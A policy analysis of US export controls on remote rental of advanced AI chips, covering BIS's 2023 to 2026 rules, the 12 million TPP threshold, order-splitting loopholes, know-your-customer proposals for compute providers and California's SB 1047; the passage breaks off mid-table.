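In October 2023 BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applied if the entity's ultimate parent company was headquartered there. A National Law Review (2026) article explains that the rule did not state whether a chip that stays in Malaysia is "for" a Chinese company that rents time on it.

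WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older BIS advice that the export regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. When BIS corrected its 2023 rules the following spring, it left open whether it would add controls on renting computing to develop large dual-use models. It also gave no guidance on how to tell where a company is headquartered, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*.

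Companies built data centres to take advantage of this gap. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but as the National Law Review article points out, there was little reason to smuggle a chip that a Chinese customer could apparently rent legally.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during the Biden administration's last days, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and treated three groups of countries differently. Buyers in 18 allied countries could have had unlimited numbers of chips. BIS would normally have refused licences for China and other embargoed countries, and for their companies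 anywhere in the world.

Each remaining country would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's speed. The allocation equals about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, would not have needed a licence.

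The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled finished models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including models trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules. A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia to train such a model would therefore have needed an American licence to bring the weights home. Models with published weights would have been exempt.

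Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned at the same time that supplying chips to a compute provider that trains models for Chinese companies would be a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it. Suppliers therefore had to be careful, but ordinary commercial rentals still appeared to be allowed.

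Two measures in 2026 came closer to regulating rentals. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed case-by-case review of licences to sell certain chips to China, on conditions that included customer checks to guard against unauthorised remote access (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). On 31 May, BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But BIS added that, "until further notice", genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

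### The licence duty of November 2026

BIS announced the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 15 November and filed it for public inspection the next day. It appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November. As an "interim final rule", it is already binding, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

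The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence when:

- someone exports advanced chips or servers, ships them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country;
- that person has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data center that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP";
- the access is to or for a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

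"Knowledge" again includes awareness of a high probability. BIS decides applications case by case, which is less strict than the presumption of refusal planned in 2025.

The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Thailand starts with only Thai customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, BIS regards the change of use as a new transfer. The operator then needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved and even if it had no part in importing them. The same requirement covers American chips built into foreign servers. BIS can also write to a company and require a licence for particular items or destinations.

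Unlike the January 2024 proposal to report foreign customers, section 744.24 includes foreign subsidiaries of American providers, and WilmerHale finds no exception for overseas data centres run by American companies. But it does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. The largest rentals from American data centres, which the 2024 proposal was designed to reveal, can therefore remain unreported.

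### What 12 million TPP can train

BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic,

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

The result is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long. The number of H100s at the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

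About 334 of the newer B200s have the same total. At 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 3.04 × 10^17 operations per second:

| Training computation | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 38 days |
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about what DeepSeek's V3 took | 126 days |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold | 381 days |
| 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold | 10.4 years |

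Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut these times by up to half. The licence duty would therefore make it impractical to train a model using 10^26 operations at one site without a licence, but a Chinese developer could still train a model the size of V3 in about four months. If training methods became three times as efficient in a year, the same cluster could take about 127 days to train a model that now requires 10^25 operations.

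Among the known rentals, INF Tech's chips total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold, and Tencent's total 540 million, or 45 times. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much each year without a licence. The threshold is also equivalent to somewhat fewer than the 1,060 H100s that Seferis and Fist would use as a rate limit to detect divided training runs.

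Like that limit, the threshold concerns computing power available at one time, and its wording sets no minimum rental period. Read literally, it could require a licence to rent 760 H100s for a single day, which would cost about $36,000. A customer could keep 750 chips for years without reaching it.

### Splitting the order

Suppose a Beijing developer rents 700 H100s in each of five data centres. Each rental provides 11.1 million TPP, just below the threshold, but together they total 55 million. BIS adds them up if the data centres are "linked", meaning that physical or digital networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Five sites run by one cloud company could easily meet this definition.

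Five unconnected companies are harder to classify. If the developer trains one model across all five, the clusters have to exchange data, which might link them. But each company would have to learn about the others, and the rule doesn't set up a central body to pool their usage figures. If the developer trains at one site after another, there may be no link.

The rule also does not clearly settle whether to combine the computing power that unrelated Chinese customers rent at one data centre, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If two such companies each rent 500 H100s, each has access to 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. Combining the totals would apply the threshold to all of a data centre's rentals to Chinese customers, so small customers could need licences because of what others rent. Counting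 them separately would better fit the aim of preventing large training runs, but would give a developer a reason to rent through several companies.

### Ownership and work for others

The rule identifies a company mainly by where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Lindqvist AI, the invented Swedish developer, could rent 30,000 H100s in Finland (475 million TPP in total) without triggering section 744.24. If a company in Beijing bought Lindqvist, the data centre would need a licence to keep renting it the chips, whether or not Lindqvist changed its model.

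How the rule applies to minority shareholdings is less clear. Suppliers have to find out whether a data centre's customers are under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of people in the restricted countries. BIS included this requirement to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats such ownership or control as enough to bring a customer within the rule, while most other law firms describe only the headquarters test. The difference could decide whether the rule covers a company like Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore but has Chinese roots.

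A customer can also bring a rental within the rule by working for someone else. BIS's explanation covers a data centre whose customer is outside the restricted countries but is doing one of these things:

- training a model for a restricted company;
- participating in the training of such a model;
- providing a model to a restricted company.

If Lindqvist agreed to train a model for a bank in Shanghai, its Finnish data centre could need a licence. This requirement prevents a Chinese developer from simply having a foreign contractor rent the chips. This part of the rule also comes closest to monitoring training itself, because the data centre has to know what Lindqvist is training and for whom.

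The last item on the list covers much more than training. If Lindqvist sold the same bank access to a finished model, it would be providing a model to a restricted company. Much would depend on whether BIS counts all 30,000 chips or only those used to answer the bank's questions, perhaps a few dozen. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres may have to rewrite their contracts to get this kind of information from customers.

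### What a chip supplier has to ask

The rule relies on chip suppliers to make data centres check their customers. If a supplier wants to sell 2,000 H100s to the Finnish data centre, it has to proceed roughly as follows:

1. The supplier asks how the data centre screens its customers, and whether restricted companies own or control any of them.
2. If the answers show no restricted use, the supplier can sell without a licence under section 744.24. It keeps the information so that it can show BIS why it had no knowledge of a restricted use.
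3. It warns the data centre that a later change to a restricted use would need a licence.
4. If the data centre plans to give a Chinese customer access above the threshold, the supplier has to apply for a licence before the sale.

If a data centre refuses to answer or does not know, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before selling, so a supplier that avoids asking questions weakens its own position. This is stricter than the January 2024 proposal, which let providers wait for evidence and did not say how hard they had to look for it.

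But the supplier still depends on what the data centre's operator tells it. A customer's real owner is especially hard to identify. If a company is headquartered in Dubai on paper, a chip manufacturer in California has few ways to check who controls it. The operator also has a commercial reason not to scrutinise a paying customer too closely.

### An exception based on the workload

The licence requirement does not apply if a data centre provides the computing only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, so one that also writes advertisements does not qualify.

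This is the one part of section 744.24 that calls for workload classification. A Chinese shopping company could rent thousands of chips abroad for its recommender system and use some of them at night to train a language model. Telemetry might not expose this, because recommender systems also need training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would correctly label both jobs as training, so it couldn't tell them apart. The data centre would need to recognise the kind of model from more detailed readings or inspect the customer's code. The exporter that files the report has even less access to this evidence.

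### Five countries with an extra licence

BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will divert chips, so the rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips and servers to these countries or transfer them within their borders, whatever their use. A sale like the one to Indosat would have needed Commerce Department approval under this requirement even if all of Indosat's customers had been Indonesian. Japan is not on the list, so Tencent's provider there faces only the data centre control.

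Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt as long as their suppliers report to BIS every month. This makes it easier for an American cloud company to expand in Malaysia than for a Malaysian one, which benefits the United States commercially. The exemption can also be defended as an aid to monitoring, because BIS can more easily demand records from American companies. But American operators can also have Chinese customers, to whom Section 744.24 still applies.

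Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, where a licence is also required except for transactions among preapproved companies. The Commerce Department can extend the list and has threatened import restrictions and stricter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Those figures would help officials find missing chips, but they wouldn't identify who rents the chips still in the data centres.

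### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centres that already gave restricted companies a "significant volume" of computing before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, so applying in time is not enough.

BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks it probably means the same 12 million TPP. WilmerHale also points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. This matters for operators that have all the chips they need. They risk penalties if continuing the service is itself illegal, but if the only consequence is trouble buying American chips in future, some may decide to keep a valuable Chinese customer and forgo those chips.

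### Customer and volume in place of training and capability

BIS wants to keep restricted companies from training or running advanced models that could help with weapons, cyber espionage or disinformation. However, the main test depends on who the customer is and how much computing it can use, and doesn't require a detected training run or any evidence about a model.

The rule avoids several technical problems in monitoring. A data centre doesn't have to distinguish training from inference, since both count, or estimate utilisation, since TPP comes from the manufacturer's performance figures. Nobody has to forecast whether an unfinished model will be able to find software vulnerabilities. In January 2024, CSET suggested that BIS might respond to large models according to the end user. Section 744.24 goes further, because the identity test applies before anyone knows whether a model exists.

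The drawback is that the test matches the danger poorly. If Vasara Climate, the invented research company, had its headquarters in Beijing, it would need a licence to simulate the atmosphere on 800 H100s. Lindqvist would not need one for a model that could help amateurs make a biological weapon, provided it was not working for a restricted company. A Chinese laboratory would not need one either if it trained a small, specialised biology model on 100 chips. The first problem is easier to fix because BIS can grant Vasara a licence, but in the other two cases BIS would receive no application to consider.

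The test makes more sense if the main purpose is to slow down China's AI industry, because a general limit on computing power doesn't need to separate dangerous models from harmless ones to do that. BIS describes the purpose as national security, which overlaps with slowing the industry. Officials would need to look at what each model can do only if the aim were the narrower one of stopping dangerous models.

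### Can BIS license a service?

BIS's power comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. According to WilmerHale, the rule appears to extend that power to remote computing services provided by foreign companies, and it is unclear whether the Act authorises every part of the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies evading existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) BIS's legal argument is that it controls the hardware. The export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item, and BIS has long restricted what foreign buyers may do with American goods. On this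 view, a chip that runs computations for a Chinese company has a Chinese end use, regardless of who owns the data centre.

The dispute is therefore about whether a data centre changes a chip's end use when it accepts a new customer. Arguably it does not, since the operator still has the chip and still rents out computing time. If a new client's nationality is enough to change the end use, a foreign engineering firm might need an American licence to do a Chinese client's calculations on the firm's own computers. BIS would probably answer that it has limited this control to very large amounts of computing, but that argument is more about policy than about what the Act allows.

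BIS seems to have the stronger case when a supplier exports new chips knowing that a large Chinese customer is waiting for them, because there is an actual export and a known end use. The case is weaker for chips that have been in a Japanese data centre for two years, and weakest for applying the 90-day requirement to an operator that is neither importing anything nor changing its service.

### A control that BIS dates back to 2023

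BIS also claims that some of these rentals needed a licence all along. It interprets its 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" in a restricted country as covering exports where the restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of a data centre's total computing. Together with the new threshold, this produces two tests that can give different answers:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s that a Chinese company rents | 2023 control, as BIS reads it | 2026 control |
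|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 (60%; 9.5 million TPP) | Licence | No licence |
| 2,000 | 1,100 (55%; 17.4 million TPP) | Licence | Licence |
| 20,000 | 1,100 (5.5%; 17.4 million TPP) | No licence | Licence |
| 20,000 | 600 (3%; 9.5 million TPP) | No licence | No licence |

The top row shows that a rental below 12 million TPP isn't necessarily safe for the supplier. INF Tech's position in Jakarta would depend on its share, and on whether BIS measures that share against the whole data centre or only the machines that Aivres supplied.

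The National Law Review article calls this reading retroactive. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments significant but contestable. The earlier advice on computing services supports the critics. So does BIS's request in October 2023 for public comment on how to deal with large models trained through rented computing. An agency can ask about adding controls when some already apply, but BIS did not tell companies then that a rental could already need a licence.

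BIS's reading still has some merit. If a supplier ships servers to a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant, the servers are naturally described as being for that tenant. The 50% threshold is much harder to derive from the phrase "for an entity", and a supplier could hardly have guessed it in 2023.

BIS adds that companies in violation should disclose the violation voluntarily. To do so, a company would have to report a sale that it may have believed was lawful, while the legal basis for calling it unlawful is in dispute. An exporter could also argue that it didn't know who would use the chips, since the older control also depends on what the exporter knew.

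### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of this by passing the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 Act so that BIS could restrict foreign adversaries' ability to access American technologies, including AI chips, "remotely through cloud computing services". The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. BIS had argued for the bill, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed new powers. That would be awkward for BIS in court, although BIS could reply that it only wanted Congress to confirm powers it already had.

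The phrase "cloud computing services" seems broad enough to include managed services. Even in a managed training service, the customer's code runs on the chips and the customer reaches them over a network. It is less clear that someone who sends questions to a finished model has access to a chip in the same sense. The November rule partly addresses this by covering customers who provide models to restricted companies.

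The bill might also let BIS regulate rentals at data centres inside the United States, such as the one in Virginia that section 744.24 does not reach, because the bill concerns access to a technology and not its movement across a border. BIS would still have to write a rule. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

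## Choosing a response that fits the model and the end user

Under the November 2026 rule, BIS mainly responds to a large Chinese rental abroad by granting or refusing a licence. An older proposal, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), would give officials more choices. Its scheme, modelled on the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks make on their clients, combines identity checks, reports to the government and a power to cut customers off.

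### Whom the scheme would check

The full checks would apply to any customer, American or foreign, whose use of computing passes a threshold. Egan and Heim first suggested setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. Two months later, in their reply to BIS's request for comments, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), they supported the threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110.

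The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and each beneficial owner's nationality, home address and identity number. It would ask for a broad description of the project and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublets the chips to. It would then monitor whether the customer's use still matched the description.

The provider would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. Egan and Heim suggest signs such as these:

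- a place on an American sanctions or export-control list;
- owners, directors or board members with strong ties to a country of concern;
- large flows of data to or from such a country;
- funding from an unclear source;
- an order for much more computing than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

Only the last of these concerns the model. The second could match many harmless companies, such as a start-up whose director also works at a Chinese university, so the consequences depend largely on what officials do with a report.

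A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme with help from BIS, NIST and the Treasury. The unit could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that had violated the scheme. A developer that truthfully described a dangerous project would not have violated it, so stopping that developer would require another power, such as an export control. Commerce may also be a less natural choice than it seemed in 2023. BIS's announcement of the November rule says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

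### Named companies or whole countries

Heim and Egan would require a licence before a company on the Entity List could rent more than the threshold amount of computing. They would let other Chinese companies go on renting, mainly because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, while nobody can recall an exported one. A buyer can also combine small shipments of chips into a large cluster without American officials knowing, whereas a provider always knows how much computing a tenant is using.

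Heim and Egan feared that a ban on whole countries would send customers to less regulated providers and push China to develop its own chips. The US would then lose business and the ability to monitor those customers. They proposed widening the restrictions once tests of new American models revealed serious dangers. They expected American companies to reach each generation of models first, which would give officials time to act before a Chinese developer caught up.

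Part of this plan no longer works because the test results were to come from reports required by Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded 13 months after Heim and Egan wrote. Switching off the chips also doesn't affect weights that the customer has already trained and copied. If the danger becomes clear only in the finished model, wider restrictions can prevent only the next model. Customers can also evade a list of names by using a different name.

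*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for broader limits by comparing AI chips with the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction, which governments control at the source. It argues that doing the same with chips would substantially limit what rogue groups can do. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) says such a step makes sense when the potential harm is large, measures at later stages don't work well enough, and a targeted restriction is available. American officials can do little about how the Chinese military uses a finished model, so the second condition favours acting early. BIS's stated aim in November of stopping companies from evading its existing restrictions also favours a broad limit. However, a limit by country does badly on the third condition because it treats a weather researcher in Beijing like a weapons laboratory.

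Past controls offer some support for Heim and Egan's worry about substitutes. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the US had largely dismantled its controls on cryptography by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through academic papers and open-source software. This precedent fits model weights better than chips, which nobody can copy for free. Satellite navigation is a closer precedent for chips, since Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems to avoid depending on one the US controlled.

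### Eight responses, from a question to a shutdown

Officials and providers can do more than allow or forbid a rental. The table lists their options roughly in order of severity, including powers that existed in December 2026 and some that Egan and Heim proposed.

| Response | Who could order it | Evidence that would justify it | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | The provider; the European Commission, if the developer sells in the EU | A large order, or readings that don't fit the declared use | A few hours' work; a dishonest customer learns that someone is looking |
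| Keep watching | The provider | A plausible explanation that nobody has confirmed | Some loss of privacy; harm may come before anyone acts |
| Report to the government | The provider, or Commerce through a reporting rule | A match with a published profile | Officials see an innocent company's plans; useless reports bury useful ones |
| Require tests or stronger security | The European Commission; a provider, as a term of its contract | A very large run, or worrying results from an earlier model | Staff time; a weak test gives false reassurance |
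| Attach conditions, such as a limit on chips | BIS, in a licence; the provider, in its contract | A known customer with one risky use or partner | Higher costs; conditions that nobody can check |
| Delay | BIS, while it considers a licence; the provider, until it has the documents | Missing or contradictory information | Idle chips and a late model |
| Refuse | BIS; the Treasury, through sanctions; the provider | A listed owner, or a serious risk that conditions can't reduce | Lost research; the customer may go where nobody checks |
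| Terminate | The provider; under Egan and Heim's scheme, the Commerce unit | A proven violation | A half-finished run, and a checkpoint that the customer may keep |

The provider appears in every row because it controls the machines, though it has a commercial reason to stop at the first two rows. BIS's powers are narrower than they may appear in the table, because they cover exports and the use of exported chips. However, BIS can act on a single case by writing to a company to require a licence. Testing is the largest gap in the US, because federal oversight of frontier models is still voluntary.

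Delaying a training run is expensive when the developer has to keep paying for reserved chips. In 2023, Heim and Egan estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would need 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost about $350 million, at $5 per chip-hour. At that rate, each day of delay would have cost $5.8 million. Lindqvist AI, with 30,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour, would lose $1.4 million a day, or about $10 million a week.

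How sure should an official be before imposing such a cost? If C is the cost of acting against a harmless customer, H the harm that the action would prevent if the customer is dangerous, and p the probability that it is dangerous, acting pays on average when

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose stopping a dangerous run is worth $1 billion. A week's delay would then be justified if the probability that the run is dangerous were about 1%. Terminating Lindqvist's run on day 60, after it has spent $86 million, would require about 8%. But a delay prevents harm only if the review finds the danger. If the review would find it one time in ten, H falls to $100 million and the week's delay requires a probability of 9%. A pause is therefore hard to justify without a good test to run during it.

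### Four customers

Four invented customers show how the scheme would work. The estimates assume 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

| Customer | Order | Operations | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder Labs, a well-known American AI laboratory | 300,000 H100s for 120 days | 1.2 × 10^27 | $1.7 billion |
| A university biology department | 100 H100s for 29 days | 10^23 | $140,000 |
| Pelican Ridge, a new company with unclear owners | 35,000 H100s for 100 days | 1.2 × 10^26 | $168 million |
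| A drone maker under US sanctions | 64 H100s for 14 days | 3 × 10^22 | $43,000 |

**Calder Labs** passes every identity check. If its order is far beyond what leading developers normally use, the provider still reports it, because size alone can match the high-risk profile. Nothing about the customer is a reason to refuse the order, and a company with this much money could build its own data centre. The concern is the model, which needs tests during and after training and strong protection for its weights, since anyone who stole them would have a $1.7 billion model. Egan and Heim's scheme doesn't itself require either measure. They suggest that if Congress or an agency made developers' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, providers could check compliance before granting access.

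**The university** is a thousand times below the threshold, so it escapes the full checks. Egan and Heim accept this, arguing that a threshold low enough to catch small specialised models would produce too much information to be useful, though they acknowledge that such models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons. Identity checks would add little, because the university is what it claims to be. The risk depends on whether the training data include dangerous viruses and whether the department plans to publish the weights. A research funder or the university's biosafety committee could ask about both before the rental begins, and could make limited release of the weights a condition of the grant.

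The scheme works best with **Pelican Ridge**. The provider asks who owns the company and where the $168 million comes from. If the company doesn't answer, the provider reports it and withholds the chips. Pelican Ridge might be a legitimate start-up with secretive investors, but then it can end the delay by naming them. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners would help with such cases, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025, so a provider would have to rely more on what the customer supplies.

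If Pelican Ridge divided its order among four providers, none would see 10^26 operations. Egan and Heim propose that providers use private set intersection to compare their lists of customers approaching the threshold. This cryptographic method shows two companies which customers they share and nothing about the rest. American competition law might still be an obstacle. Egan and Heim note that federal officials have accepted well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information, and ask for similar guidance here.

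The drone maker also stays far below the threshold, but it is on the Treasury's list of blocked persons. American companies generally may not do business with anyone on that list, so the provider should refuse an order of any size. If the company were only on the Entity List, Heim and Egan would let it rent small amounts of computing, arguing that a few chips offer it little it couldn't get at home.

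That reasoning is doubtful for weapons. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small model that makes an attack drone more accurate, or lets cheap drones hunt in groups, can matter more strategically than a far more powerful general model put to harmless uses. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that cloud monitoring could stop such models, because a drone maker can train one on a few dozen ordinary chips bought through a shop. Refusing to rent to a known weapons company is still worthwhile, because a wrong refusal costs only $43,000 in lost business. But to recognise the company when its employee opens an account in a cousin's name, the provider needs basic identity checks on every account, which Egan and Heim mention as a possible addition to their scheme.

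The four cases show that risks from the model and risks from the customer need different responses. When a trustworthy customer trains a dangerous model, the appropriate response is to test the model, secure it and limit its release. Cutting off the customer's access to chips would mostly do damage. For the drone maker, no test result would make the rental acceptable. The scheme handles differences between customers fairly well because its high-risk profile consists almost entirely of facts about them. It is little help with Calder Labs or the university, where an official would need evidence about the model that a provider can't supply.

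### What banks' reports can teach

American banks have to identify their customers, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the Treasury. They file millions of suspicious activity reports a year.

Egan and Heim describe what the system costs but not how often the reports help anyone. They cite an industry estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on compliance with rules against financial crime. That is well over a hundred times the 2024 budget of FinCEN, the government office that receives their reports, which was $229 million, with funding for 350 staff. These figures don't measure how much crime the reports prevent. A count of reports wouldn't either, because a bank may file one mainly to protect itself.

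Penalties strongly affected bank reporting. Regulators barely enforced the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply across the industry, as did customers' attempts to stay below the reporting limits. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should be willing to impose substantial penalties from the start. The episode also suggests that a provider afraid of a fine may report every large customer without investigating any of them, a danger Egan and Heim discuss less.

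A threshold of 10^26 operations would produce few reports. BIS expected no more than 15 American companies to pass its thresholds in 2024, and a small office could read 15 reports carefully. Heim and Egan similarly argue that reporting rules for computing would cost less than financial rules, which affect every customer and every transaction over $10,000. But Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations for detecting divided runs. Far more customers would reach that limit, and officials could then receive many reports from companies that have done nothing unusual, as happens in banking.

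For customers below the threshold, Heim and Egan recommend that providers report totals instead of individual customers, telling the Commerce Department every six months how much computing they had sold to each region. A sudden rise in small Chinese rentals might mean that developers were splitting up their training runs, or moving minor work abroad to free their own chips for training. The totals would be cheap to collect, but rentals by a Chinese developer's front company in Dubai would be counted under the wrong region.

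### California's shutdown requirement

California nearly wrote similar duties into law. The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill is best known for its duties on developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with fast internal links and a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the section as "know your customer" requirements.

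The duties would apply when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, which generally meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator would have to:

1. record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
2. assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
3. check the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
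4. log the internet addresses from which the customer connected;
5. keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
6. be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

Unlike BIS's January 2024 proposal, the bill didn't distinguish between American and foreign customers. It didn't require disclosure of beneficial owners, so Pelican Ridge could have complied by giving a company name, a bank account and a telephone number.

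The bill didn't say when the operator should use the shutdown ability required by the sixth duty. A developer had to describe in advance when it would shut down its own model and consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the section on clusters contained neither requirement. These omissions matter because the operator had to be able to stop models in use as well as training runs. Stopping a training run mostly hurts the developer, but stopping a model in use could cut off a hospital that depends on it.

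In practice the operator would probably have acted under its own contract or after a court order. The Attorney General could have sued over violations and asked a judge for an injunction. A cluster operator's fine would have been at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. Those fines are very small compared with a $168 million order, and far below the penalties in BIS's proposal. California's later law, SB 53, puts its duties on developers.

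### When the run ends before the review

Heim and Egan suggest that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and end a customer's access at 100% if the identity checks are still incomplete. Suppose Lindqvist rented its chips week by week without announcing its plans. The dates would depend on how the provider counts:

| Point reached | Counting at 40% utilisation | Counting at peak speed |
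|---|---|---|
| 50% of 10^26 | Day 48 | Day 19 |
| 80% of 10^26 | Day 77 | Day 31 |
| 100% of 10^26 | Day 96 | Day 39 |

With the more realistic count, the provider would cut Lindqvist off four days before the end of a 100-day run, when the latest checkpoint would be almost as good as the finished model. The cruder count gives a much better warning. Heim and Egan reply that this should be rare, because a customer that needs tens of thousands of linked chips has to negotiate for them beforehand. Most reviews could therefore begin when the customer places the order. The November rule creates a harder timing problem because it sets a 90-day deadline for data centres that already serve restricted customers. A 100-day run that began when the rule took effect would be 90% complete by that deadline.

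A pause can make up for a slow review if a customer who is cleared can resume the run where it stopped. The provider would save a checkpoint and keep the chips reserved. If the government had to pay for the idle chips when a pause proved mistaken, it would order fewer pauses. If the customer had to pay, officials would have less reason to hurry. Both problems would be reduced by a short fixed limit on the pause, after which the run resumes unless an official gives written reasons for extending it.

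Appeals are harder to combine with secrecy. American law protects banks from lawsuits over the suspicious-activity reports they file and forbids them to tell the customer. Providers would want the same protection from lawsuits, since without it Lindqvist could sue over a report that made it lose an investor. Secrecy would keep customers from correcting mistaken reports, but telling them about a report would give them a chance to copy their latest checkpoint to another country. A reasonable compromise might be to keep reports secret but require notice and a quick appeal as soon as anyone delays or stops a customer's work.

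The grounds for appeal also differ. An injunction under California's bill would have put the evidence before a judge. A company cut off by its provider could rely only on its contract. A company that BIS refused could challenge the agency's authority over remote computing, which WilmerHale considers unsettled, but a court might take longer to rule than the company needs to train several models.

### How long a refusal delays a capability

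Even a correct refusal may become less effective over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models groups that compare the value of a dangerous capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, the cost falls as chips and methods improve and knowledge spreads. More groups then find it worth acquiring, so the authorities have more of them to watch. Enforcement can eventually take more work than the authorities can sustain, even if they never relax the rules.

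Sytsma concludes that cloud access rules buy "a limited window of time", without putting a number of months on it. A simple calculation, separate from RAND's model, gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a refusal forces a customer to pay k times as much, through smugglers or slower chips, and the cost of the capability halves at a steady rate. The customer then has to wait until the cost has fallen by a factor of k:

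extra delay = halving time × log₂(k)

| Refusal multiplies the cost by | Cost halves every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 months | 5 months | 9 months |
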